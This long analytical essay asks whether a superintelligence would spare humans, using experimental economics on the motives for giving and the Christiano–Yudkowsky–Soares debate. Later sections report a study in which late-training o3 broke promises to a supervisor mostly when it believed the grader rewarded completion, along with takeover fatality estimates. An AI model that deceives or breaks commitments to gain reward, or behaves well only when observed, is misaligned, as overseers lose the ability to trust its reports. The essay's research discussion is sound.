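Human generosity is evidence about an AI only if the AI shares its causes, so it matters how much of human giving each cause explains. When Arnault gave €50 million to his old engineering school, he reportedly wanted to write his name into its history. Few people would expect that motive in a superintelligence. Someone who pushes banknotes through a poor neighbour's letterbox at night presumably has a different motive.

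Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, suggested that people may give because of social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the desire for a "warm glow", as well as plain altruism. Warm glow is the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, apart from the good it does. The table lists five motives and the behaviour that would distinguish each from the rest.

| Motive | What the giver wants | How to recognize it |
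|---|---|---|
| Concern for the recipient | The recipient to be better off, whoever brings it about | Gives in secret, but gives less if someone else has already helped |
| Warm glow | The satisfaction of giving | Gives in secret, and gives as much as ever if someone else has already helped |
| Reputation | Other people's good opinion | Gives less when nobody can find out |
| Expected return of favours | Something back later | Gives less to people who can't repay, or won't know whom to repay |
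| Discomfort at refusing | To escape the unpleasantness of saying no | Says yes to a request, but takes trouble to avoid hearing it |

Of the five motives, only concern for the recipient is kindness in Christiano's sense. A donor at a charity dinner may have all five at once and couldn't say how much each contributed, so economists have tried to remove them one at a time.

### Concern or warm glow?

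Concern and warm glow are hard to tell apart because both can lead people to give when no one is watching. Economists separate them by changing how much other people give. Suppose you plan to give $20 to a hospital, and the government then taxes you $5 and passes it to the same hospital. If you care only about how much the hospital gets, you will cut your gift to $15, so you still pay $20 in total and the hospital still receives it. If you also enjoy giving, you will cut your gift by less than $5, because paying a tax doesn't feel like generosity. Andreoni proposed warm glow largely because donors cut their gifts by much less than the full amount of the tax.

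One simple way to write down what such a donor wants is

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

where x is the money the donor keeps, G is everything the charity receives from anyone, and g is the donor's own gift. The strength of concern is α and the strength of warm glow is β. If β is zero, the donor doesn't mind who pays.

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) estimated how strongly people are motivated by concern for the recipient and by the "warm glow" of giving itself. The experimenters matched each participant with a child between 1 and 12 years old whose house had suffered serious fire damage. The participant could pay for books that the Red Cross would give the child. Nobody else but the experimenters contributed to that child's books, so they controlled exactly what the child would get without the participant's help. When the experimenters moved a dollar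 from the participant's budget to the child's, participants cut their gifts by 97 cents if the experimenters were contributing little, and by 82 cents if they were contributing a lot. On average, the estimated warm glow was less than a twentieth as strong as the concern for the child. Only nine percent of participants seemed to give purely for the warm glow.

This is good evidence that people can care about a stranger for the stranger's sake, although a child who has just been through a house fire is an especially sympathetic stranger. The difference between 97 and 82 cents also matters, because once others have nearly met a need, another dollar does less good, and the pleasure of giving explains more of what people still give. Notre-Dame's later donors gave in that situation, but a superintelligence deciding whether to leave Earth its sunlight would be more like someone who is a child's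 only source of help.

### When nobody can find out

In an ordinary dictator game, the experimenter knows what each player did. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991; published in a journal in 1994) reports a version in which even the experimenter didn't know. In each session, fourteen students in one room each got an envelope. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held twenty blank slips. Each student opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept any ten of the twenty pieces of paper, and sealed up the rest for a student in another room.

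Every returned envelope was equally thick. A recipient who found only blank slips couldn't tell whether the sender had been selfish or had never had any money. A fellow student handed out the envelopes and kept the record, which had no names on it.

Over three sessions, 36 students had money to share. About two thirds of them gave nothing, and only four gave $3 or more. In an earlier experiment with an ordinary dictator game, about a fifth of the dictators gave at least $4. Hoffman and her colleagues concluded that people share mostly because they care what others think, and that they are in effect buying esteem. They quote the diary of Diamond Jenness, an ethnologist who travelled in the Arctic in 1913. He saw a year's earnings in fox skins hanging unguarded outside an empty cabin. He thought the skins were safe because so few people lived there that a thief could hardly escape detection.

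The data don't fully support the conclusion. A third of the students still gave something, and one gave $9 out of $10. The boxes and blank slips may also have suggested to students that the researchers expected them to be selfish. When Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Rami Zwick ran their own anonymous dictator games in the 1990s, they found anonymity made no clear difference.

Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, note that in a later version of Hoffman's game, people still shared about 40 percent of the time. They then had the dictators earn the money by answering test questions. When the money was earned and the dictators were completely anonymous, more than nine in ten gave nothing. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a gift from a machine that has built its own Dyson shell, but less so for people who only want to keep what they have, since most of List's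 students did not take money their partners had earned.

### Paying to leave the game

Hoffman's recipients at least knew that someone in the other room might have had money to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested how much that knowledge matters. Students at Carnegie Mellon University, acting as dictators, first decided how to split $10 with an anonymous partner. Before the partner heard about the game, the researchers unexpectedly offered the dictator $9 to leave. If the dictator accepted, the partner would get nothing and never learn about the game.

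A dictator who cares only about money should refuse to leave with $9, because staying allows them to keep $10, and one who cares about the partner should also refuse, because staying allows a split of $9 and $1. Yet over two studies, 20 of 61 dictators took the $9. Of the 43 who had planned to give something, 17 took it, leaving their partners with nothing.

The researchers then ran a private version in which the partner would never know where the money came from. Any gift arrived with a note calling it an additional payment for the day's work. Only one of 24 dictators paid to leave this version. The dictators evidently didn't mind deciding how to split the money, as long as their partner couldn't be disappointed in them.

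Dana and colleagues describe such a dictator with a short formula, which in slightly different letters is

U = 10 − g − a × |e − g|

Here g is the gift, e is what the dictator thinks the partner expects, and a is how much the dictator minds giving less than that. Suppose e is $5. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 5a, and giving $5 is worth 5. Leaving is worth 9, because a partner who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. Leaving is therefore the best choice for anyone whose a is above 0.2.

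The formula can't explain all of the giving. Someone who gives more than $1 only to meet expectations should always prefer to leave with $9, but 26 of the 43 people who had planned to give stayed and gave. In the private version, where the partner expected nothing, 13 of 24 dictators still gave. The average gift there, counting those who gave nothing, was $1.79, about two thirds of the $2.67 average in the ordinary game that the researchers ran alongside it. With so few people, that drop could be due to chance.

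The experimenters could still see these private gifts, so some dictators may have been trying to impress them. In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) ran a game in which even the experimenter couldn't tell who gave. In a second version, the recipients also didn't know they were part of an experiment. Dictators gave no less in the second version. Koch and Normann concluded that the people who still give under such conditions do so for reasons of their own.

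Dana and colleagues end with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take over the kingdom. They point out that the ring made Gyges invisible, not invincible. A man whom nobody could punish might still behave well because he hated others to see him do wrong. A superintelligence would probably have less to fear from humans than any king has from his subjects, but that doesn't settle whether their opinion would restrain it.

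### The fundraiser at the door

In laboratory experiments on giving, people usually give away the researchers' money. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, studied people who were asked for their own. Fundraisers visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting either for a well-known local children's hospital or for a charity in another state that few people had heard of. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they didn't want a visit.

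When a plain flyer warned households of a charity's visit, 9 percent fewer opened the door, and 23 percent fewer did when the flyer had a box they could check to refuse the visit. If people enjoy giving, a warning should bring more of them to the door. The plain flyer didn't reduce donations, perhaps because some keen donors made sure to be home. Without a warning, about 7 percent of households gave to the hospital and 5 percent to the other charity. The option to refuse a visit cut these shares by 28 and 40 percent, respectively.

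Nearly all the lost gifts were $10 or less. Larger gifts became slightly more common, but the increase could have been due to chance. Hardly anyone who avoided the fundraiser gave in a more convenient way instead, since only one household in the experiment donated by post or online.

From these results and a companion experiment on paid surveys, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that saying no to the hospital's fundraiser felt as bad as losing about $3.75, and saying no to the other charity's fundraiser felt as bad as losing $1.44. They also estimated that three quarters of the people they visited had no concern for these charities, and that half of those who gave would rather have missed the visit. But the study covers only small gifts to someone at the door. People who turned the fundraiser away may have given generously to causes they had chosen themselves.

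People who avoid a request to give may still care about the poor. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston before Christmas. When the bell ringers only rang, few shoppers avoided them. When they also said "please give today", donations rose sharply. But if only one door had a bell ringer who asked, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went in or out another way. Andreoni and colleagues think many of these shoppers knew they were soft-hearted and avoided the request as a dieter avoids a cake shop, because they expected to feel sorry for the poor and then either give or feel guilty.

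The experiment had flaws, including a side door that the researchers hadn't realized customers were using, but a later replication also found that people avoid the request. *Avoidance of Altruistic Triggers* (Figueroa, Mol and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,400 people, in which some could avoid an appeal to their sympathy and others could avoid social pressure. Both increased donations and drove people away, but the appeal to sympathy drove away more people. So part of what looks like social pressure in the Chicago study may be real concern that people were trying not to feel. But that concern does little for the people who need the money if potential donors can escape it by avoiding the request.

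### How well the findings have held up

The most direct recent test suggests that fewer people will pay to escape than the original experiments implied. In a preregistered study, *What you don't know, can't hurt you*, Fanghella, Ibanez and Thøgersen (2025) offered participants a costly way out of a dictator game in which the recipient was an environmental charity. The exit reduced donations, but only nine percent of participants took it, compared with a third in Dana's studies. This may be because people find it easier to disappoint a charity than a person in the same room.

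A much firmer related finding comes from a game that Dana designed with two other colleagues, in which the player takes either $6 or $5. In one version, the partner gets $1 if the player takes $6 and $5 if the player takes $5, so being generous costs the player a dollar. In the other version, the partner's payments are swapped, so taking $6 is better for both of them. The player doesn't know which version it is, but can find out for free.

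*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with a sample about six times as large and again found that people act more selfishly when they can avoid knowing. It also retested two other well-known results about excuses for not giving and found weaker effects than in the original studies. *Reluctant altruism*, a 2025 review by Vu and Molho, reports that across 22 studies where people could avoid knowing, 40 percent chose not to look, and the share of generous choices was 16 percentage points lower than when everyone knew the payments.

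Vu and Molho distinguish giving from "giving in", and think people give in more from guilt than from fear of what others think. An analysis of 117 studies found that being observed makes people only slightly more generous. In an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, publishing their choices online made almost no difference. This counts against Hoffman's view that people give mainly to gain esteem. People also want to think of themselves as decent, even when nobody else can see what they choose.

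### A $77 gift from someone without peers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stranger named Tom asks a rich woman named Claire for $77 at a dinner with her friends. Claire values a dollar for Tom as much as ten cents for herself, so her concern for him is worth $7.70 to her. She would also pay $10 for the warm glow of giving, $40 to look generous to her friends, $5 for the chance that Tom will do her a favour one day, and $20 to avoid the awkwardness of refusing. She gives if these amounts add up to more than $77.

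In the next case, she has no friends, no reputation, no use for Tom's favours, and no discomfort or guilt at turning him down. In the last column, her position is the same, but Tom needs the $77 for medicine that will save his life, which is worth $1 million to him.

| Motive | At the dinner | Without peers | Without peers, Tom's life at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for Tom | $7.70 | $7.70 | $100,000 |
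| Warm glow | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Reputation | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Return of favours | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Discomfort at refusing | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $82.70 | $17.70 | $100,010 |
| Does she give $77? | Yes | No | Yes |

Without her peers, Claire stops giving to Tom, although she cares about him as much as before. Her friends were responsible for most of the gift at the dinner, so someone watching would have overestimated her kindness. But concern is the only motive in the table that must grow with Tom's need. Saving a life might give her a stronger warm glow too, but the glow doesn't have to match the good she does. Once his life is at stake, she would pay even if she valued his dollar at a hundredth of a cent. If she didn't care about him at all, he would die, because she would have only the $10 of warm glow as a reason to give.

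Warm glow is also less dependable than it looks in the table. Andreoni and colleagues call it a placeholder for more specific motives, many of them social, so some of it might disappear if Claire's friends did. It isn't tied to Tom either, because if she only wants to feel generous, she can give to an animal sanctuary instead and feel just as good.

Yudkowsky's side can therefore argue that people's visible generosity is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would treat humans. Much of that generosity depends on living among equals whose opinions matter and whose requests are hard to refuse, and a superintelligence might have no equals unless other AIs were its equals. Christiano's side can reply that people still give when nobody will ever know, and that concern for the recipient is the most likely reason for much of this giving.

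How much giving would remain without social pressure hardly matters for the sunlight question. Even if social pressure accounted for two thirds of what humanity does for the weak, the remaining third of Christiano's millionth would be about 700 times the share needed for the sunlight.

But a third of a millionth is an average, and a single superintelligence might differ from it. Two thirds of the students in Hoffman's experiment gave nothing when nobody could find out what they gave, though the smallest possible gift was a dollar.

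It is also unclear whether the students who gave were acting out of concern or habit. Dana and colleagues suggest that caring about appearances is mostly automatic, because it has been so useful to people living in groups, and that we can't just turn it off when it serves no purpose. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, that most people wouldn't pick their noses in view of a passing train, even though they will never see the passengers again. A student alone with a cardboard box has had some twenty years of practice at sharing while others watch, so removing the audience for an afternoon can't show how someone who had never had one would behave.

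## Whether an AI would have any such motive, and on whose terms it would give

Humans grow up among other people, as their ancestors did, but a superintelligence would have a very different history. Christiano and Soares disagree about whether training would leave it with even a trace of concern for humans, and about whether humans would like how it acted on that concern.

### Where human kindness came from

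Evolution kept whatever helped people leave descendants, and caring about others seems to have helped. According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of debts and kinship, so a general warmth toward the people nearby, who were usually allies, served as a rough substitute. Our ancestors also understood others by imagining themselves in their place, and they later adopted religions and a belief in objective moral truth, though that could easily have gone differently. Christiano's impression is that Yudkowsky would give an alien species perhaps a 5 percent chance of ending up kind, and an AI made by today's methods almost none.

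Soares gives reasons why machine training needn't repeat these accidents. Kindness helped our ancestors win allies, but a mind could win them without feeling anything for them, through a long record of honesty or by letting others inspect its thinking to confirm that it would keep a bargain. Empathy may depend on a quirk of the brain. People probably use much of the same machinery to understand others as to run their own lives, so imagining someone else's pain hurts a little. An AI might predict people with one part of itself and pursue its goals with another, in which case it could understand their pain perfectly without minding it. Soares compares people who expect all minds to be kind to someone who has seen only animals and so expects every powerful machine to taste good when cooked.

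Soares also responds to the more hopeful argument that an AI might come to care about others if it grew up among people who rewarded kindness and punished cheating. Among humans, those who fake concern haven't replaced those who really feel it, perhaps because people are good at spotting fakes. He says that even an AI raised this way could differ from humans in how long its patience lasts, what it counts as cheating, and what kind of power corrupts it. It might be generous for years and then betray people in a situation where no human would have thought to worry.

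### Ten causes or one

Christiano thinks a long list of possible causes suggests that kindness is more common. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has an even chance of occurring in a new species. If kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 will be kind, but if any one of them produces a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 will have some. He thinks the causes add up as in the second case, so a species without some of them would probably have others, and he sees no reason to believe humans were unusually lucky.

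The experiments on giving fit this picture fairly well. When researchers removed the audience, or kept the recipient from knowing about the game, many people gave less but some still gave. But all of those people had human brains. If every cause on the list works only in a mind that feels something when it imagines another's suffering, the causes aren't independent, and an AI without that ability could lack all of them.

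Soares might also object that every species would think its own quirks were common. Christiano answers that any species able to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind to it, so people didn't pick that question because they happen to be kind. Someone who expected AIs to enjoy ice cream, by contrast, would be generalizing from a human quirk.

He adds that the messier a mind's goals are, the more chances it has to care a little. Suppose its goals have n separate pieces, and each has an independent chance p of including some concern for existing weak creatures. The chance that at least one piece does is

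1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI's goals have a hundred pieces, and each has a one percent chance of including some concern for humans, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. Yudkowsky uses the number a hundred when he argues that more energy will always serve some piece of a jumbled set of goals. The same training shapes all the pieces, so they wouldn't be independent, and the true figure could be far lower. But Christiano's argument needs only a tiny amount of concern. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were about 90 percent sure that an AI's concern would be less than one part in a trillion, although he estimated that humans, the only intelligent species we know, have more than one part in a million.

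Training also pushes AIs toward kindness, or at least toward seeming kind. They learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and companies reward them for doing what people like. Yudkowsky expects this to produce something that resembles kindness only in familiar situations. He compares it to evolution, which made people want food and sex, after which they invented ice cream and condoms. Christiano replies that human kindness survived the same change of circumstances, although the pressures behind it were, if anything, weaker. He accepts that differences between brains and machines could lower the chance of a slightly kind AI to half or somewhat less, but he calls a figure near zero "a joke". He seems right to reject so low a figure, since nobody understands training well enough to be that sure, but this uncertainty doesn't show that the chance is high either.

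### Language models playing dictator

Unlike superintelligences, language models can be experimented on. They first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, so one commenter expected them to start with about as wide a range of kindness as people show in books and online. The commenter also expected training to be helpful and harmless to make them kinder. Another replied that a person's kind words usually come from a wish to be kind, but a model's need not.

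Researchers have given these models the dictator game many times. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries in this and several other games. Where the chatbot differed from typical people, it tended to be more generous and cooperative. It behaved as if it valued its partner's money as much as its own, which means w = 1 in the equation V = w × B. If a superintelligence had such a w, humans would have little reason to fear losing their sunlight.

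More recent studies give reasons not to take the generosity at face value. The prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tells a model that it is a decision maker paired with another player, and asks how much of $100 it will give away, in whole dollars. Two other versions add one word, calling the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. This lets researchers compare what happens inside the model when only that word changes. But because an experimenter can so easily ask the same model to play either character, it is hard to know whose generosity the game measures.

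The wording of a prompt matters even when it doesn't assign the model a character. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gave several models the instructions from experiments on people, and warns that slight changes to a prompt can significantly affect what a model decides. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to split pots of $5 to $15 in whole dollars, and phrased the request in several ways. It also induced sadness in the models by two methods. Models that reason before answering gave more when "sad", as people do, while the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent. These models may have picked up something that works like a human feeling, or they may have learned how sad people behave in stories and experiments, and we can't determine which from the size of the gift.

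A model can also learn what people approve of. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated how appropriate various gifts were in a dictator game. Giving nothing scored −0.75, giving 5 scored 0.78, and giving 7 scored 0.37. If people with these views score a model's answers during its training, it will learn to give about 5, whether or not it cares who gets the money.

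Giving also costs the model nothing, because a chatbot that types "50" has no money to lose, while a student who gives away $5 has less to spend. The model has probably also read about the dictator game hundreds of times, and it has no real power over the other player, who usually doesn't exist. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about easygoing people who seem to have no ambition to change the world. They have never had the chance to take it over, so we can't infer much from the fact that they haven't. We also can't infer from a model's generosity with imaginary dollars that it would leave people their sunlight.

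### A promise with something at stake

A better test would require the model to give up something its training has taught it to pursue in order to be kind or honest. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran such a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and an automatic grader strengthens whatever scores well. None of these versions had safety training.

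The researchers used invented documents to teach some copies of each version that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They taught other copies the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. Each percentage in the table comes from about 300 trials.

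| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version in the last row kept its promises mostly when it believed that the grader wanted it to, so the 9 percent alone would make it look very honest. It resembles a donor who gives for the sake of reputation and stops when nobody can find out. A superintelligence that spared humans for a grader's approval would lose that reason to spare them once it controlled the grader or no longer needed its approval. Højmark and colleagues also quote a model that recognized one of their simpler tests and reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that reasons this way could give away half its money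 in every dictator game without caring about anyone.

The finding bears on the one argument for Yudkowsky's side that Christiano found compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were still fairly stupid. If it had kept shaping us long after we became clever, people might have become kind only when it benefited them. AI companies, by contrast, keep training their systems as they get smarter. Christiano thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, and he agrees that long enough training on such cases would remove it. In the promise experiment, honesty was a disadvantage whenever the grader rewarded only finished work, and by late in its training o3 had become much more sensitive to whether the grader did so.

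The trend may not hold for every model. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and reported that the effect didn't appear. A course project on one model can't overturn the o3 result, and Olmo's training may have been much lighter. But the finding suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model care mainly about its grader.

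Other researchers are trying to work out when it does. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking starts out rare. A trick that works in one kind of task is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader will reward can help in every kind. So the more varied the training, the rarer reward-seeking can be at the start and still come to dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs. They hope that finding the pressures behind misaligned traits will let developers address the cause.

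Concern for people probably helps a model in fewer training tasks than working out what the grader rewards. For example, a program that checks code has no feelings for the model to consider. The traits a model has before reinforcement learning also matter. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how reinforcement learning can further favor traits that are already common when it starts. Human writing might therefore give kindness a head start, as Christiano hopes, and a company that wanted to preserve it could try to strengthen it before reinforcement learning began.

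### Five dollars for the fish

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI were willing to spend a trillionth of its resources, in precisely the right way, on what existing weak creatures want. He doubts that an AI would have the right version of this trait, which he calls pseudokindness because he thinks the word "kindness" has too many other associations.

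He says he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led them to become wiser creatures and learn the meaning of friendship. He would be helping fish in both cases, but he likes the second future better, even though the fish might have preferred to stay fish.

This changes the inequality. V > C compares sparing humans with doing nothing for them, but an AI that cares about humans may have other plans for them. Let V₂ and C₂ be the value and the cost of the plan it likes best among these, such as replacing us with a nobler version of humanity. It leaves people as they are only if

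V − C > V₂ − C₂

If both plans would take only a small share of the AI's resources, the difference in resources hardly matters, and the AI does whichever it prefers. A larger solar system makes both shares smaller without affecting the choice. This is Soares's best argument, because it explains how an AI could care enough to spare Earth's sunlight and still not leave Earth alone. The AI could avoid the choice by making a second copy of humanity and treating the two differently, but Soares doubts that even people would do that for aliens.

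Trying to do exactly what people want has its own problems. Soares imagines an AI that grants everyone's wishes, leaving only the most careful people alive and well. The AI would have to decide whether to let a baby grow up if the baby doesn't want to. Teenagers might commit themselves forever to a foolish philosophy if given the power. People might agree to every small step and still end up somewhere they would have hated at the start.

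Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes asking, and that someone whose help is strongly disliked tries something else. He imagines a weak alien species waiting for humans to arrive. One alien thinks the humans will probably leave them a trillionth of the universe, while another insists that the humans will remake alien society in some way as bad as murder. Christiano clearly finds the second prediction less plausible, because people who want to respect others generally let them run their own lives. One commenter added that anyone afraid of ruining an alien's life could just leave the alien alone.

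People have treated weaker groups in both ways. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, landed on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean and took six of its people to Port Blair, hoping to make friends. The two adults fell ill and died, and he sent the four children home with presents. Today India forbids anyone to go near the island, and it has left the islanders alone even though they have killed several outsiders who did. That supports Christiano, since a country of more than 1.4 billion people is giving a small group what it seems to want. But this came after a century of unwanted visits, and Portman's shows that someone who means to be friendly can still do harm.

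The earlier formula gave a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred goals includes some concern for weak creatures. If only one in a hundred such concerns were of a kind that people could live with, the chance would fall to about one percent. If nearly any ordinary concern would be acceptable, because the AI could ask people what they wanted, the chance would stay close to 63 percent. The exchange persuaded Soares that an AI was somewhat more likely to keep people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

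Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggests that an AI might start out kind to existing people and stop after thinking about it for long enough. It could decide that people who happen to be alive deserve no more than all the people who might have existed, some of whom it would like better. He compares this to a modern person who no longer worries about the gods their ancestors served because they stopped believing in them, not because they became cruel. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, finds it implausible that most humans would choose human extinction after reflection, whatever philosophers might conclude. He is probably right about humans, but Habryka's argument is harder to dismiss for an AI, which could examine its own feelings far more thoroughly and rewrite the ones that seemed inconsistent.

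### Keeping something other than people

An AI with very little kindness might look for the way to satisfy it that uses the fewest resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts. That is nearly 500 times the power eight billion human bodies use, and probably enough to grow their food under lamps, but it is only about 0.2 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People could survive on it in shelters, but without natural sunlight outside. A billionth would be enough to keep Earth's natural sunlight too, and Christiano says that at this level he doesn't think humans even have to die.

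But a commenter on Yudkowsky's thread pointed out that once machines start taking Earth apart, air and food are no longer readily available. Someone has to build a habitat in space, move people into it and maintain it. An AI that cared about humans a little might not care enough to do that work.

It could also decide that copies of humans are good enough. In the commenter's story about GPT-100, the AI says that simulated humans would serve its research just as well as real ones and take far fewer resources to run. It plans to set them back to 1999, before AI had influenced them, which it calls the peak of humanity. Another commenter imagined an AI that would rather have one more happy human than one fewer, but that really wants a particular computation that occurs in human brains. If nothing stopped it, it would cover the world with chips that imitate that part of a brain. A motive like this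 can look just like kindness as long as only people can satisfy it.

Some commenters expected a superintelligence to keep humans comfortably as pets. One objected that people would then have no say in where civilization went. Another thought that being a happy pet was still better than being dead, and that many people today live good lives without depending on their own strength. On the narrow question of survival, the second commenter has a point. But a pet's life depends on what its owner likes, and people have bred wolves into pugs, which are popular with their owners but often struggle to breathe.

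Faint human motives could also include cruel ones. When someone suggested that AIs might pay extra for things humans had made, another commenter worried that AIs might have less harmless tastes, and thought this worry outweighed the hope. If a jumble of goals is likely to include a trace of kindness, then by the same argument it is likely to include a trace of cruelty. People keep dogs as companions, but some people make dogs fight. Christiano set spite aside in his original comment, which was fair in a reply to people who expected indifference. But those who argue that AIs will inherit some human feeling need to explain why they would inherit mainly the good part. One answer is training, since companies reward models for kindness and punish cruelty. However, a model that only wanted reward would have learned neither kindness nor cruelty.

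### Whether a little kindness would last

Competition might gradually eliminate any kindness AIs had toward humans. One commenter expected many AIs to build new AIs. Those best at seizing resources would leave the most successors, until hardly any concern for humans remained. Christiano thinks selection against tiny amounts of kindness is too weak for that, and a calculation supports him. Suppose one AI spends a billionth of its income on humans and an otherwise equal rival spends nothing. If the rival grew from one kilogram of machinery to the mass of all ordinary matter in the observable universe, the kind AI would be only about one part in eight million smaller.

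Sparing people may delay an AI as well as reduce its income, though, and the delay matters much more in a race. If machines' industry doubled every year and the kind AI started a month late, its industry would stay almost 6 percent smaller than its rival's. That could decide which AI got the best sites or won a war. AIs could avoid this by agreeing not to race, and Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that they would do so before their industry boiled the oceans. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, is less hopeful. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

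### What people now think the odds are

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a long online supplement that answers objections. They think everyone would almost certainly die if anyone built a superintelligence with methods like today's. Soares had been a little less definite in his exchange with Christiano, where he wasn't sure he would put more than 90 percent on the claim that an AI's version of caring would leave people dead. The original argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* is narrower and covers only an AI that is truly indifferent.

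Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and guesses that, on average, about half of the people now alive would die, with about a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He thinks the AIs' industry would kill everyone by default, for example by overheating the planet. But keeping people alive would probably delay that industry by less than a month, and he estimates that the AIs would lose less than a billionth of everything they could ultimately reach.

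He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at 85 percent, and the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20 percent. The AIs might, for example, be too impatient, be caught in a race, or never get around to it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 percent, which he rounds to 70. He raises this slightly because the motive might be strong, or the AIs might not want to expand so fast.

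| Cause of death | Chance that many or most people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | about 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | no figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

An argument about sunlight can easily overlook the last row. An AI might be willing to spare people once it was in charge and still kill billions of them while taking control. A tiny amount of kindness wouldn't prevent this, because killing people might noticeably improve its chances of success.

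Greenblatt's 85 percent estimate includes motives other than kindness. AIs might also keep humans alive because aliens they met later, or distant civilizations they could reason about but never contact, might reward them for it. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance that AIs would care for any of these reasons at only 10 to 15 percent, and the chance that they would care because of kindness left over from training at 1 percent. The reader argued that if people had managed to make an AI care about humans in a lasting way, it probably wouldn't have taken over. That is a good reason to lower the estimate, since a takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly wrong. But 1 percent seems too low if Christiano is right that a trace of kindness can arise without successful alignment, as it did in humans.

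If the reader's 10 to 15 percent replaces Greenblatt's 85, and a motive is still enough to save most people about 85 percent of the time, the chance that industrial expansion kills most people rises from about 25 percent to around 90. So the difference between Greenblatt's forecast and a nearly hopeless one comes mostly from one guess about whether the AIs would have any reason to keep humans alive. Another forum writer, who expects some AIs to turn on humans even when doing so badly harms the AIs' own interests, also estimates about 89 percent expected deaths after a takeover.

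Greenblatt doesn't think people should act very differently depending on whether the average share of humans who die is 25 or 90 percent. Humans would have lost control of their future in either case, and he would want to prevent that even if the AIs let everyone live.
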